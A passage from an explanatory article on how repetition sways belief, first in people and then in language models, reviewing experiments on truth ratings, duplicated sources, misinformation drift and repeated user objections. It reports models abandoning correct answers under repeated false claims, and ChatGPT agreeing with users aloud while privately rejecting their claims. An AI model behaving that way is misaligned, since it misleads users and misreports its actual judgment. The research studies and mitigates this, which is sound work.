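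The model also predicts that the effect should shrink or reverse when a source mostly tells falsehoods. In an online experiment with 4,947 people, participants first saw 16 news headlines and said whether they would like, comment on or share them. For one group 12 of the 16 were true, and for the other only 4 were. Both groups then rated how much they believed a longer list of headlines, which included three true and three false ones they had already seen. Repetition raised belief much less in the group that had seen mostly false headlines, and most people in that group showed no illusory truth effect.

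This seems to conflict with *Reading is believing*, in which an unreliable source didn't weaken the effect. Memory may explain the difference. Students who read a mixture of reliable and unreliable statements had to remember which was which, but someone who has just seen a mostly false feed can distrust all of it. If so, people are fairly good at adjusting to an unreliable environment and much worse at keeping track of one unreliable source among reliable ones.

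### One voice counted as several

A listener who forgets where a claim came from can easily count the same evidence more than once. In the example above, someone who treats one witness's three statements as if they came from three witnesses ends up at 0.25 instead of the correct 0.75.

The economists DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel called this *persuasion bias* in 2003 and modeled its effect on a group of people who keep talking to each other. The people in the model repeatedly revise their opinions based on what they hear, without allowing for some of it being repeated.

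Suppose Ann, Bob and Cat have each estimated the length of a bridge with equal care. Ann and Cat talk only to Bob, and Bob talks to both. In every round of talks, each person replaces their estimate with the plain average of it and those they have just heard. They eventually agree on a figure that gives Bob's original estimate a weight of 3/7 and the others' 2/7 each, whereas a fair average would give each 1/3. Bob knew no more than the others, but his estimate kept coming back to him through Ann and Cat, and he counted it again each time. In a larger network, a well-connected person could have far more influence than their knowledge deserves.

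Repetition also seems to make people overestimate how many others hold a view. In experiments that Weaver and colleagues reported in 2007, participants learned the opinions of members of a group. When one member gave the same opinion three times, participants thought more of the group shared it than when that member gave it once. Their estimate was almost as high as when three different members each gave the opinion. The researchers proposed that people judge an opinion's popularity partly by how familiar it feels, and that one person can make it feel very familiar by repeating it. PsyBlog's *Illusion of Truth Effect* (2023) describes the same effect in meetings, where one person can make an opinion seem like the group's view by repeating it a few times.

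A person could mistake one group member's repeated opinion for the majority view without believing the opinion. But people often take agreement as a sign of truth, so the repetition could persuade them indirectly by making the opinion seem widely shared.

### When someone insists

So far the listener has been free to make up their own mind, but when another person is waiting for an answer, agreeing can have advantages unrelated to whether the claim is true.

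Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s are the classic demonstration of conformity. A participant sat with a group who were secretly working for Asch, and everyone said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth in length. On most rounds the others all gave the same, plainly wrong answer. Participants went along with them about a third of the time, although people who did the task alone almost never made a mistake.

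A single opponent had hardly any effect, even though that person contradicted the participant round after round. Participants gave the wrong answer about 14% of the time with two opponents and about 32% with three, and larger groups added little. So Asch's result resembles the case of three witnesses more than that of one witness who keeps repeating the same claim. Up to a point, it would even be reasonable to doubt one's eyes when three other people say they see something different.

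But much of the conformity was only on the surface, because participants went along with the group far less when Asch let them write their answers privately. Psychologists distinguish *acceptance*, in which a person comes to believe what others say, from *compliance*, in which the person says it to avoid a quarrel or an awkward silence but privately disagrees. The dinner guest who mutters "fine, a hundred" is complying. Asking the guest again in private is a simple way to check.

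Repeating a message can also backfire. Cacioppo and Petty (1979) had students listen to a persuasive message one, three or five times in a row. Agreement rose at first and then fell, whether the message argued for something the students wanted or something they didn't. When the students listed their thoughts, the number of objections fell and then rose. Cacioppo and Petty proposed that early repetitions give people a chance to take in the arguments, while later ones bore or irritate them and leave them time to think of objections.

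In Hassan and Barber's trivia experiments, by contrast, ratings levelled off but did not fall. Someone who keeps saying "six arches" at dinner without giving reasons is in a worse position than Cacioppo and Petty's speaker, because the repetition is likely to annoy listeners and gives them nothing new to take in.

Either the illusory truth effect or compliance can therefore occur without the other. A reader who has seen a claim three times in a feed may find it slightly more believable a week later without telling anyone. A guest may concede the point at dinner and believe none of it. Both effects can also occur in the same person. Suppose the guest still privately says "eight" on the way home, but a week later, in a quiz full of other claims about bridges, rates "six arches" as slightly more likely than a guest who never heard the argument does. The concession was compliance, and the higher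 rating could be the illusory truth effect. An experimenter who recorded only what the guest said at dinner could not distinguish the two.

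## Whether models rate repeated statements as truer

Two experiments have compared language models' truth ratings of repeated and new statements, much as psychologists do with people. The first, in 2023, found that an older OpenAI model rated repeated statements as truer, an effect that looked much like the one in people. The second, in September 2026, tested four newer models and got a different pattern from each.

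### A thousand people and a thousand runs of GPT-3

Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023), in *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, ran the same experiment on 1,000 people and on text-davinci-003, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that is no longer available. They wrote about 200 statements and kept 100 that varied in how true, interesting, cheerful and important they seemed. Examples include the statements that the Slateford Aqueduct has 100 arches, that death metal is very popular in Finland and that spiders have exactly six legs.

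Each person rated two batches of 32 statements on scales from one to six, and half the statements in the second batch had also been in the first. Each rating was for truth, interest, importance or sentiment (how sad or cheerful the statement was). One person might rate how interesting the aqueduct claim was and a few minutes later how true it was, while another rated its truth both times. Asking about four attributes let Griffin and colleagues check whether repetition raised only truth ratings or ratings in general.

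The model went through the same sequences of statements as 1,000 simulated participants. Griffin and colleagues gave these participants no age, occupation or politics, so they differed only in which statements they rated, what they rated them for and in what order.

To summarise the results, the researchers fitted a line to the average ratings of the 100 statements:

r′ = r + offset + tilt × (r − 3.5)

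Here r is a statement's average rating from participants who had not seen it before, r′ is its average from those who had, and 3.5 is the middle of the scale. The offset is how much repetition adds to a statement that starts in the middle. The tilt is how much that addition changes for each point higher the statement starts. For GPT-3's truth ratings, the offset was 0.54 and the tilt was −0.18, so a statement that started at 2.5 would rise to

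2.5 + 0.54 − 0.18 × (2.5 − 3.5) = 3.22

A statement that started at 5.5 would gain only 0.18. People's truth ratings had an offset of 0.26 and a tilt of −0.15, which would raise a statement from 2.5 to 2.91. The negative tilts may partly reflect the limits of the scale.

The offsets for all four attributes were as follows:

| Attribute in the second rating | People, different attribute first | GPT-3, different attribute first | People, same attribute twice | GPT-3, same attribute twice |
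|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.26 | 0.54 | −0.07 | 0.00 |
| Interest | −0.03 | −0.20 | −0.04 | 0.02 |
| Sentiment | −0.04 | 0.03 | −0.13 | −0.05 |
| Importance | −0.11 | 0.00 | −0.16 | 0.15 |

Both people and GPT-3 rated a statement as truer after rating something else about it, but neither gave it higher ratings in general. Only the increases in truth ratings, 0.26 for people and 0.54 for GPT-3, differed reliably from zero. The modest human effect is consistent with earlier research. Ye and colleagues pooled 182 studies and estimated the illusory truth effect at 0.37 standard deviations, after correcting for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects. GPT-3's effect was about twice as large as the human one, but its confidence interval ran from 0.22 to 0.95, so the true effect could have been about the same size as in people.

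GPT-3 matched people less closely in other respects. It gave the claim about six-legged spiders an average truth rating of 6.0 when the claim was new, while people gave it 2.0. The effect of repetition also varied more from statement to statement in GPT-3 than in people. GPT-3's sentiment and importance ratings had no clear offset, but both had a tilt of −0.19, with confidence intervals that excluded zero, so low ratings tended to rise after exposure and high ones to fall. People's ratings showed no clear tilt of this kind. Griffin and colleagues' conclusion that the model showed the same pattern as people therefore holds better for the offsets than for the tilts.

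### What "exposure" meant for GPT-3

People remember the first batch when they rate the second, but GPT-3 kept nothing between requests, so Griffin and colleagues had to decide how a model could have seen a statement before. They considered training it further on the statements, which would leave a trace in the weights, but thought this was more like learning facts at school. They also considered continuing the first transcript, but GPT-3 rated long lists reliably only if it wrote out each statement again beside its rating, so the transcript would have contained every statement twice.

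Instead, they began the second prompt with a summary of the first batch, followed by the new list of statements to rate. For example, the summary might include the model's earlier rating of "Most frogs are green" as "quite uninteresting".

This is similar to giving a person all their earlier answers before the second half of a test. GPT-3 didn't have to remember anything, so the experiment can't show whether the effect would last once the earlier text was removed. The wording of the summary might also matter. GPT-3 may have given higher truth ratings because the statement appeared twice, or because the prompt described it as one the model had already considered. A control in which the same statements appeared earlier without ratings would help separate these possibilities, but the experiment didn't include one.

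The summary also makes it hard to interpret the result for statements that GPT-3 rated for truth twice. In people, the missing effect fits Bell and colleagues' finding that judging truth at the first encounter can remove the illusory truth effect. But the prompt included GPT-3's earlier truth rating, and if GPT-3 copied that number, the offset would be zero whether or not a focus on accuracy had any influence. The estimate is also imprecise. Its confidence interval, from −0.36 to 0.44, rules out an effect as large as GPT-3's 0.54 but not one as large as people's 0.26.

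Griffin and colleagues suggest several reasons why a model might show the effect. Its internal activity may differ when it processes a statement for the second time, a little like fluency in people, and this difference may make the model more likely to answer "true". The model may have learned to respond this way from text in which people treat often-repeated claims as true, or it may have picked up a pattern that is not really in the text. Ratings alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

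### One post in five feeds

In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) moved the test to a simulated social media feed. They used Griffin and colleagues' 100 statements and four small models: Google's Gemma-3-4b, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and OpenAI's GPT-5-nano. In the first three names, the number before the "b" is roughly how many billions of weights the model has.

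The prompt told the model that it was a Twitter user and showed it five feeds, one after another, with four posts in each. One post appeared in all five feeds, and the other 15 appeared once. The model could repost each post, comment on it or do nothing, but it had to react to at least one post per feed. Then, in the same conversation, it rated four statements on a scale of one to seven for truth, importance, sentiment or interest. One was the repeated post, and the other three were new.

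For each statement, the researchers made ten versions of the feeds with different surrounding posts and ran each version three times. They also ran the three models other than GPT-5-nano at both a low and a high *temperature*, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's answers. This came to 336,000 ratings. The average differences between repeated and new statements were:

| Attribute | Gemma-3-4b | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-5-nano |
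|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | +0.98 | +1.01 | +0.10 | −0.04 |
| Importance | +0.61 | +1.18 | −0.15 | 0.00 |
| Sentiment | +0.70 | +0.38 | −0.32 | −0.08 |
| Interest | +0.08 | +0.53 | −0.11 | −0.26 |

Repetition raised truth ratings by about a point in Gemma and Qwen and only slightly in Llama, with no detectable effect in GPT-5-nano. GPT-5-nano rated repeated posts as less interesting, and Llama rated them lower on measures other than truth.

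These numbers are not directly comparable with those from 2023, because the scale has seven points instead of six and the model saw the repeated statement five times instead of once. A one-point rise is about 17% of the range of a seven-point scale, while GPT-3's offset of 0.54 was about 11% of the range of a six-point scale. The four extra exposures might explain some of that difference, although Hassan and Barber found that in people the second encounter adds the most.

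The large number of ratings makes the averages look more certain than they are. Bouleimen and colleagues report that temperature made no difference and that repeated runs gave practically identical ratings. If so, the three runs at each of two temperatures produced nearly the same answer six times, but the main analysis counts each one separately. Correcting for this could make the test statistics up to about 2.4 times smaller (the square root of six). After a reduction that large, the truth effects in Gemma and Qwen would still be clearly significant, but Llama's average rise of 0.10 would not. A separate analysis avoided this problem by using one average per statement, and it did find a small positive offset in Llama's truth ratings.

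### Is Gemma's effect specific to truth?

Bouleimen and colleagues conclude that Gemma shows a genuine illusory truth effect, because its truth ratings rose more than its other ratings. They describe Qwen's result as mere exposure, because its importance ratings rose more than its truth ratings. But Gemma's importance and sentiment ratings also rose, by 0.61 and 0.70 points, whereas people's ratings of these attributes did not rise in the 2023 experiment. Gemma's result therefore looks like a general rise in ratings that was larger for truth, which matches the human result less closely than their conclusion implies.

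Even the extra rise for truth depends partly on the measure. Bouleimen and colleagues also fitted the line from the 2023 experiment, with the midpoint changed to 4 for their seven-point scale. At the higher temperature, Gemma's offset was 0.87 for truth and 0.88 for importance, so repetition added about the same amount to both ratings for a statement that started in the middle of the scale.

The average rises differ because the two sets of ratings started in different places. Gemma gave new statements an average of 3.78 for truth and 4.52 for importance, and statements that started higher gained less. Putting these averages into the formula gives the expected rises:

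Truth: 0.868 − 0.365 × (3.78 − 4) ≈ 0.95

Importance: 0.882 − 0.550 × (4.52 − 4) ≈ 0.60

These are close to Gemma's actual rises of 0.96 and 0.58 at this temperature. If its importance ratings had also started at 3.78, the formula would predict a rise of 1.00, slightly more than for truth. The evidence that repetition affects truth more than importance therefore depends heavily on the starting ratings.

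In both Gemma and Qwen, truth ratings have a larger offset than sentiment and interest ratings. Gemma's offsets were 0.59 for sentiment and 0.35 for interest. Qwen's offsets at this temperature were 0.91 for truth, 1.00 for importance, 0.45 for sentiment and 0.64 for interest. The two models look fairly similar by this measure, and it is hard to see why one should have the human effect and the other only mere exposure.

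Bouleimen and colleagues ran this test only on models, so we don't know how people would respond to it. The people in the 2023 experiment had seen each repeated statement only once before. People who saw a post in five feeds might also rate it as more important, and if so, Gemma's general rise would look more human.

Results for opinions are another reason for doubt. According to *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect*, repetition makes people rate opinions as truer too. Bouleimen and colleagues analysed ten of their statements separately as opinions, and Gemma's truth ratings for these did not rise (the difference was −0.10), although its sentiment ratings rose by 0.73. The sample is small and mixed, though. It includes "Slavery is evil", whose truth rating probably has little room to rise, and a claim about the date of one of the emperor Trajan's campaigns, which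 isn't an opinion.

### Reposts and surrounding posts

The models also responded to posts in the feeds. In a sample conversation that Bouleimen and colleagues publish, the repeated post claims that a small number of women have tetrachromatic vision and so see more colours. The model ignores it in the first three feeds, reposts it in the last two and then rates it 5, "possibly true".

When the model rated the claim, its context already contained two of its own decisions to share it. Those decisions, rather than seeing the post five times, might have led to a high rating. The model also had five chances to repost the repeated post, one chance to repost each of the other posts, and none to repost the new statements. Sharing could explain why ratings of importance also rose, since a user who shares a post twice presumably thinks it matters. One could test this by comparing runs in which the model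 shared the repeated post with runs in which it ignored it, or by having the model only read the feeds.

The surrounding posts also had a large effect on ratings. Differences between feeds accounted for 25.3% of the variance, about as much as differences between statements (24.3%). Repetition, the choice of model and the attribute together accounted for only 6.4%. In a preliminary analysis without GPT-5-nano, the standard deviation between feeds was about one point, as large as the average effect of repetition on Gemma's truth ratings. Someone who tried the aqueduct claim in a single feed could easily mistake the influence of the other posts for an effect of repetition.

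The experiment does not show which features of the other posts mattered. The 25.3% also does not measure how much the effect of repetition varied between feeds, because the analysis allowed overall ratings to differ between feeds but assumed that repetition had the same effect in all of them.

A general preference for the familiar could also enter a model during training. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) examined ten reward models, which score possible answers so that developers can train chat models towards the ones people prefer. More frequent English words tended to get higher scores, which the paper compares with the mere exposure effect. With the word "best" in the prompt, the pattern was statistically significant in all ten models. But common words are more often positive, and after the researchers adjusted for this, the pattern remained significant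 in only two. With "worst" in the prompt, it was significant in seven models before the adjustment and eight after. The scores reflect general preferences rather than judgments of truth, so this pattern could be a source of a mere exposure effect but not of an illusory truth effect.

### Stronger models

We can't infer from either experiment how the strongest current models would behave. GPT-3 is long out of date, and Bouleimen and colleagues chose small models because they run quickly enough for simulations with many users. They had also tried three other models in a pilot. One Mistral model kept commenting on the feed when it should have been rating statements, another gave answers that were hard to process automatically, and a DeepSeek reasoning model wrote out so much reasoning that it exceeded the length limit. Their results therefore come from models that could follow this procedure.

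The lack of an effect in GPT-5-nano is weak evidence that more recent models resist repetition, because it comes from one small model. We can also infer little from it about resistance to other kinds of influence. Bouleimen and colleagues cite a study that found a 54.7% shift in the stated beliefs of GPT-5, a larger model, after ten rounds of discussion. A discussion can supply arguments, which the repeated post did not.

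Size alone may not determine whether a model shows the effect either. In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) tested 45 models for eight human biases, not including the illusory truth effect, and found that larger size reduced bias in only 39.5% of cases. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a family of biases in which the form of information distorts judgment, but only by checking whether the order of two options changed a model's choice. Bouleimen and colleagues knew of no direct test of the illusory truth effect in models other than the 2023 one, and nobody seems to have published a replication of their own test.

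*Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) found evidence that repeated claims can keep a model giving a false answer. It studied models that arranged meetings through shared message boards. Some of the models acted as adversaries and falsely claimed that a participant would be travelling all week. The researchers took 220 cases in which a model had accepted this claim and asked the question again. With the whole conversation in its context, the model gave the false answer 58% of the time. Removing the one message the answer seemed to depend on most reduced this only to 50%, but removing the repeated false claims reduced it to 2%.

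The other copies could evidently support the false answer when one was missing. But this experiment recorded answers rather than ratings of truth, and the fall to 2% came from removing the false claims entirely, not just their repetition. Isolating the effect of repetition would require comparing the model's answers when it sees a single copy with its answers when it sees several.

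## How repeated passages outweigh better sources

Schuster and colleagues compared the effect of one copy of a claim with that of two in 13 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) with 3 to 72 billion weights. They gave the opposing claim a better source to test whether a second copy could outweigh it.

Schuster and colleagues showed models pairs of conflicting tables. One pair gave different birth dates for a fictional small business owner called Sarah Kim, October 1986 and August 1987, and the model had to pick one by answering "A" or "B". The researchers also invented the sources, among them the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights and a social media user called @AthleticStub3286, so nothing a model had learned about real agencies or newspapers could affect the result.

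### How much a source counts

A model may lean towards one date for reasons that have nothing to do with its source. Schuster and colleagues therefore asked each question with and without sources and subtracted:

source preference = P(A, with sources) − P(A, without sources)

Here P(A) is the probability the model gives to answer A. Suppose a model gives 1986 a probability of 0.52 when neither table has a source. If this rises to 0.66 when 1986 is attributed to the registry and 1987 to a social media user, the model's preference for the registry is 0.14, or 14 percentage points. Many models also favour the first table or the second because of its position, so every question was asked with the tables in both orders.

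The models used information about sources in a fairly sensible way. Overall, they ranked governments highest, then newspapers, then individuals, whether named people or social media users. Eleven of the 13 models put both governments and newspapers above both kinds of individual. The models also favoured newspapers with large circulations. This preference disappeared when the researchers relabelled the circulation figure as an article ID, so the models weren't just responding to big numbers.

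### A second witness or a second copy

Schuster and colleagues then tested one government table against social media users in three ways. The last column shows how much the extra name or copy changed the source preference, on average across the 13 models.

| What the model saw on the social media side | Copies of the table | Users named | Average shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One table naming two users | 1 | 2 | 6.2 |
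| One user's table, shown twice | 2 | 1 | 30.0 |
| Two users' identical tables | 2 | 2 | 33.9 |

All 13 models switched to the social media side when it had two tables, even if both came from the same user. The models stayed with the government when two users' names appeared above a single table.

Repeating the same user's table moved the models by 30 points, and attributing the duplicate to a second user added only about 4 more. A model that counted sources would instead ignore the duplicate and respond to the second user. Giving little weight to the second name is defensible, since two users who post identical tables may well have copied from each other. The 30-point shift is much harder to defend, because a duplicate from the same user adds almost no evidence, as with the witness who says "six arches" three times.

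All 13 models favoured a table with a source over one without when each appeared once, but most switched to the unsourced table when it appeared twice. Repetition had a stronger effect when neither table had a source, so sources still had some influence.

A duplicate table adds both more words and another labelled item to the list. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) tried to change only the number of items. They gave four models the same 160 words supporting an answer, either as one record or split into four. Splitting the text raised the probability of that answer by 10 to 33 percentage points.

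However, the four-record version had extra headings and labels. When both versions had the same six slots and the same length, the effect shrank to between 0.6 and 13 points. In a further test with invented products, splitting up the text made one of the four models less likely to give the answer it supported. Outright copies had a more consistent effect. Four copies of a record moved all six models that Liu and colleagues tested, by 9 to 52 points. The extra item may explain part of what Schuster and colleagues found, but probably not most of it.

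### Telling a model to ignore copies, and training it to

To counter the effect of repetition, Schuster and colleagues told the models to assess the credibility of the sources and added, "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." This moved the models back towards the better source. In the Qwen models, it weakened the effect of one user's duplicate more than that of two users who agreed, as one would want. But when the weaker side had two tables, only the largest Llama model returned to its original ranking of sources.

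Training worked better. Schuster and colleagues took Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, and made two versions of it. The "teacher" stayed as it was, and the "student" had a small set of extra weights that training could adjust. The teacher answered a question in which each table appeared once. The student answered the same question with one table repeated, and the training adjusted its weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. The student also practised on questions without repetition, so that it would not lose its preferences between sources. The quantity to minimise was

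L = 0.2 × D(teacher, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher, student with repetition)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they match. In both terms, the teacher's input never contains a repeated table. A final round of training used only the first term.

The training questions covered 12 fictional entities and used newspapers and named people as sources. The test covered 361 other entities and used governments and social media users as sources, so the student could not succeed by memorising names. The test prompt also included an instruction to consider credibility.

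| Gemma-3-4B, in percentage points | Original | Trained, with credibility prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for government over no source | 29.6 | 21.5 |
| Shift when the unsourced table appears twice | 45.9 | 9.6 |
| Preference for government over social media | 3.4 | 9.1 |
| Shift when the social media table appears twice | 33.2 | 7.2 |

The effect of repetition fell by 79.2% when the other table had no source and by 78.3% when it came from social media. In the original model, both shifts were larger than the preference for the government's table, so the second copy reversed the choice. After training, both shifts were smaller than that preference. The prompt caused part of the drop, so these percentages overstate the effect of training alone.

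Software could delete exact duplicates like these before the model saw them. Training would be more useful for copies that differ in wording or layout, but Schuster and colleagues did not test it on those. They also forced the models to choose a letter without any reasoning, and a forced choice can hide some models' uncertainty. In a test without repetition, they offered "Can't be answered" as a third option. Most models rarely used it, but Qwen2.5-32B gave it an average probability of 59% when the tables had no sources.

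### Longer texts and free answers

Models still favour repeated claims when they can answer in their own words. Kurfalı and Östling (2025), in *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack*, hid three incompatible statements in about 5,000 words of Wikipedia text. In one example, the statements gave the capital of the invented country Xaltruvia as Dralveth, Fyrundell and Zequarith. Each statement appeared once, twice or five times.

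In all eight open-weight models, repetition made a statement more likely to be the model's top answer, but the size of the effect varied widely. If each of the three statements would otherwise come top a third of the time, Kurfalı and Östling's estimated odds ratios imply that a statement that appeared five times would come top 54% of the time in Llama-3.3-70B, 74% in Qwen2.5-7B and 97% in Llama-3.1-8B. These figures apply when all the statements are at the start of an unrelated text and the repeated one comes first. Other arrangements strengthened or weakened the effect.

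Few replies showed that the text contradicted itself. On average, 83% named a single answer and only 3% declined to give one. In a pilot with 50 texts, two stronger models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, consistently noticed the contradiction and usually declined to choose an answer. But Kurfalı and Östling (2026), in *Conflict Blindness*, describe a later study in which 12 models, some of them from the GPT-5 family, also mostly gave one answer. The prompt in that study asked for only a name. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports that models flagged more contradictions without this restriction, but still missed a large majority. That study varied the language of the statements and did not test repetition, so it does not show how much a second copy would sway these newer models.

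Repetition can outweigh a variety of sources even when the repeated passages are paraphrases. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, gave four models up to ten documents that contradicted their initial answer to a yes-or-no question. Paraphrases of a single document changed the answer in 70% to 77% of cases, depending on the model, while the same number of different documents did so in 63% to 68%. In Llama-3.1-70B, different documents changed the answer more often when there were only one or two, but paraphrases overtook them as the number grew.

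This comparison is less controlled than the one with the tables, because a version of GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, which may have been clearer than passages taken straight from the web. Repetition also mattered less when the model had already seen a document on each side. Llama-3.1-70B then responded more to different documents than to paraphrases, though some smaller models still responded more to paraphrases.

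Naphade also asked the models to reason step by step, which changed the average probability of "yes" by less than half a percentage point. But the request came after the models had given their first answers, and changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. A model that reasons before it answers might be better at spotting copies.

### Repeating a falsehood the model can correct

In all these experiments, the claim either competed with another claim in the context or concerned a disputed question. In *Understanding Knowledge Drift in LLMs through Misinformation*, Fastowski and Kasneci (2024) instead used trivia questions that each model had already answered correctly. For instance, they told the model that Alfred Hitchcock directed *2001: A Space Odyssey*, repeating the sentence up to ten times, and then asked who directed the film. The table shows the percentage of correct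 answers.

| Times the false statement appears | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7 | 98.2 | 100.0 | 82.9 |
| 1 | 92.1 | 78.1 | 51.6 | 35.9 |
| 2 | 75.9 | 64.2 | 35.2 | 23.1 |
| 5 | 71.0 | 59.2 | 28.7 | 18.2 |
| 10 | 68.7 | 57.8 | 26.5 | 15.8 |

GPT-4o's accuracy fell 7 points when the passage first appeared and another 16 when it appeared a second time. The other three models' accuracy fell most at the first appearance. In all four models, eight more copies lowered accuracy by only 6 to 9 points in total. When the prompt asked for a true answer, GPT-4o still got 81% right after ten copies, but Llama-2-13B hardly improved.

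The models also became more confident in their wrong answers as the copies accumulated. Fastowski and Kasneci suggest that repetition convinces the models of the falsehood. However, the set of wrong answers changed with the number of copies, so the confidence averages cover different questions. They also did not repeat an irrelevant sentence ten times, which would have shown how much of the drop in score came from a long and strange prompt. A single irrelevant sentence lowered GPT-4o's score to 95.8%, so a little over half of the drop from a single false statement seems to have come from its content.

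Extra copies of a claim do very little when no other claim competes with it. Ross, van der Vegt, Koopman and colleagues (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, asked four models about fictional events and gave them only documents that supported the right answer. Llama-3.1-8B answered 72.6% of questions correctly with one document and 72.1% with five copies of it. With five documents of different kinds, such as a news story, a blog post and an encyclopedia entry, it answered 87.8% correctly. The copies evidently did not help the model find answers it had missed, but different accounts often did.

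### Copying and predictability

Models may be sensitive to copies partly because they learn to continue patterns. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson and colleagues (2022) studied *induction heads*, components of the attention mechanism that do this. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of the sequence ABCAB. An earlier attention head has added to each item information about the one before it, so C includes the information that it followed B. When the model reaches the second B, the induction head uses that information to find C and makes C more likely to come next. In the same way, if the context says that the Slateford Aqueduct has 100 arches, "100" becomes more likely the next time "the Slateford Aqueduct has" appears.

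Simple arithmetic shows how this could favour repeated claims. Suppose an induction head finds every earlier passage that fits and divides its attention equally among them. If one passage says eight arches and n passages say 100, the share of attention that goes to "100" is

n / (n + 1)

The repeated answer's share of attention is a half with one copy, two thirds with two and ten elevenths with ten, so each extra copy adds less. If no passage contains the answer eight, the share is already 1 with a single copy and more copies can't raise it. That would fit the result of Ross and colleagues. This is at best a rough picture, because real attention heads don't have to divide their attention so evenly, and in the trivia experiment the rival answer came from the model's weights.

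More recent work confirms that these induction heads matter for continuing patterns. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when they were switched off in small models learning artificial sequences, performance fell to chance in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights and got much worse in one with 3 billion. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference. But copying is not automatic, since *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) reports that induction heads in Llama-2-7B attended to a repeated item in some sentences but not in control sentences.

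Copying exact words also can't explain everything above. Schuster and colleagues' models answered with a letter, so they had to connect the repeated date with the matching option, and Naphade's paraphrases varied the wording. Something in these models must respond to repeated claims as well as repeated words, but none of these experiments identifies it. In *Conflict Blindness*, Kurfalı and Östling list three possibilities for what happens to the contradiction inside a model: it never registers, it registers early and then gets lost, or it registers but repetition or some other feature overrides it. They plan to look for the contradiction in the models' internal activity.

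Research on a more familiar fault, in which a model gets stuck repeating a sentence, is also relevant. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu and colleagues (2022) found that the more often a sentence appeared in the context, the more likely the model was to produce it again. The effect was stronger for sentences that were likely to begin with, and for these it approached its ceiling after a few repetitions. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes later work on how this happens. Certain neurons amplify the copying signal from induction heads, but some loops instead arise when attention collapses onto uninformative tokens such as line breaks.

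Researchers also disagree about whether such loops come from repetition in the training text or from the model's copying machinery, according to *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026). The two explanations may be connected, because there is evidence, cited in the paper, that repetition in the training text affects whether a model develops induction heads, which copy earlier text.

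This rise in likelihood resembles processing fluency, in that a sentence is easier for a person to read the second time and easier for a model to predict when it is already in the context. But a person who rates the capybara claim as truer has to infer that it is probably true from how easy it was to read. A model completing "The capital of Xaltruvia is" needs no such inference, because repetition that makes "Dralveth" a more likely next word also makes it a more likely answer.

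The resemblance would be closer if statements that became easier to predict also got higher truth ratings, because a rating such as "5" does not repeat any of the statement's words. To test this, researchers would have to measure how predictable each statement became after repetition and check whether that explained the change in its rating.

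## Whether repeating an objection adds to its effect on a model

A model receives ten copies of a sentence in one prompt all at once, whereas a user who repeats an objection over several turns gets a reply each time. If a model says that the Slateford Aqueduct has eight arches and the user says 100, the model may give in immediately. If it doesn't, the user can keep saying "100", and the question is how much each repetition adds to the effect.

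One way to test whether repeating an objection adds to its effect is to measure how often a model changes its answer at each objection, counting only conversations in which it has kept its original answer until then. If 1,000 conversations reach the third objection with the original answer intact and 20 of them change there, the rate is 2%. This rate should rise or at least hold steady from one objection to the next if the pressure builds up, and fall if most of the effect comes from the first objection. The total number of changed answers can't be used to test this because it includes the effect of the first objection.

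### Four turns of "I believe"

In an early test, *The Earth is Flat because*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2023) used a scripted user to dispute correct answers that five chat models had just given to easy questions. For example, when a model answered that Jonah was swallowed by a whale in the Bible, the user replied that it was Noah. In the repetition version, the user sent up to four messages, each consisting of "I believe" and the same false claim. In three other versions, the user began with the bare claim and then sent up to three longer passages with invented evidence, invented credentials or an appeal to emotion.

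After each message, the researchers asked the original question again as a multiple-choice question, with "don't know" as an option. They left this exchange out of the transcript so that it could not affect the next turn. This hidden check matters because a model's reply to the user often differed from its answer to the question. In a quarter to nearly half of the conversations, depending on the set of questions, ChatGPT agreed with the user at some point while still rejecting the false claim in the hidden check, much as a person may concede aloud without being persuaded.

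Xu and colleagues measured the effect of repetition by dividing the share of wrong answers after four turns by the share after one. For ChatGPT and GPT-4, this ratio ranged from 1.42 to 2.00 across four sets of questions. The table shows two of those sets, which used the same questions, but the user only denied the right answer in one and named a wrong answer in the other. The first column can be calculated from the other published figures.

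| Model and user's claim | Wrong after one turn (%) | Wrong after four turns (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, "not Jonah" | 42.1 | 64.4 | 1.53 |
| ChatGPT, "Noah" | 27.3 | 43.4 | 1.59 |
| GPT-4, "not Jonah" | 9.2 | 13.7 | 1.49 |
| GPT-4, "Noah" | 1.8 | 3.6 | 2.00 |

GPT-4 had the highest ratio but the smallest increase in percentage points. Its errors doubled from 1.8% to 3.6%, a difference of about eight questions. ChatGPT's errors on the same questions rose by 16 percentage points, a ratio of 1.59.

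Repetition was never the most effective of the four strategies. Of the 20 combinations of model and question set, invented evidence was most effective in 15 and invented credentials in five. Repetition did sometimes beat one or two of the other strategies. When the objection named a wrong answer, repetition produced more errors in ChatGPT than the emotional passages did (43.4% against 40.6%). Repetition affected GPT-4 much less than invented evidence did. Its error rate was 13.7% after four bare denials of the right answer and 50.2% after one denial followed by invented evidence. Part of that gap could come from length, since the passages averaged more than 200 words and the repeated claim was a single sentence.

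### How chance can look like persuasion
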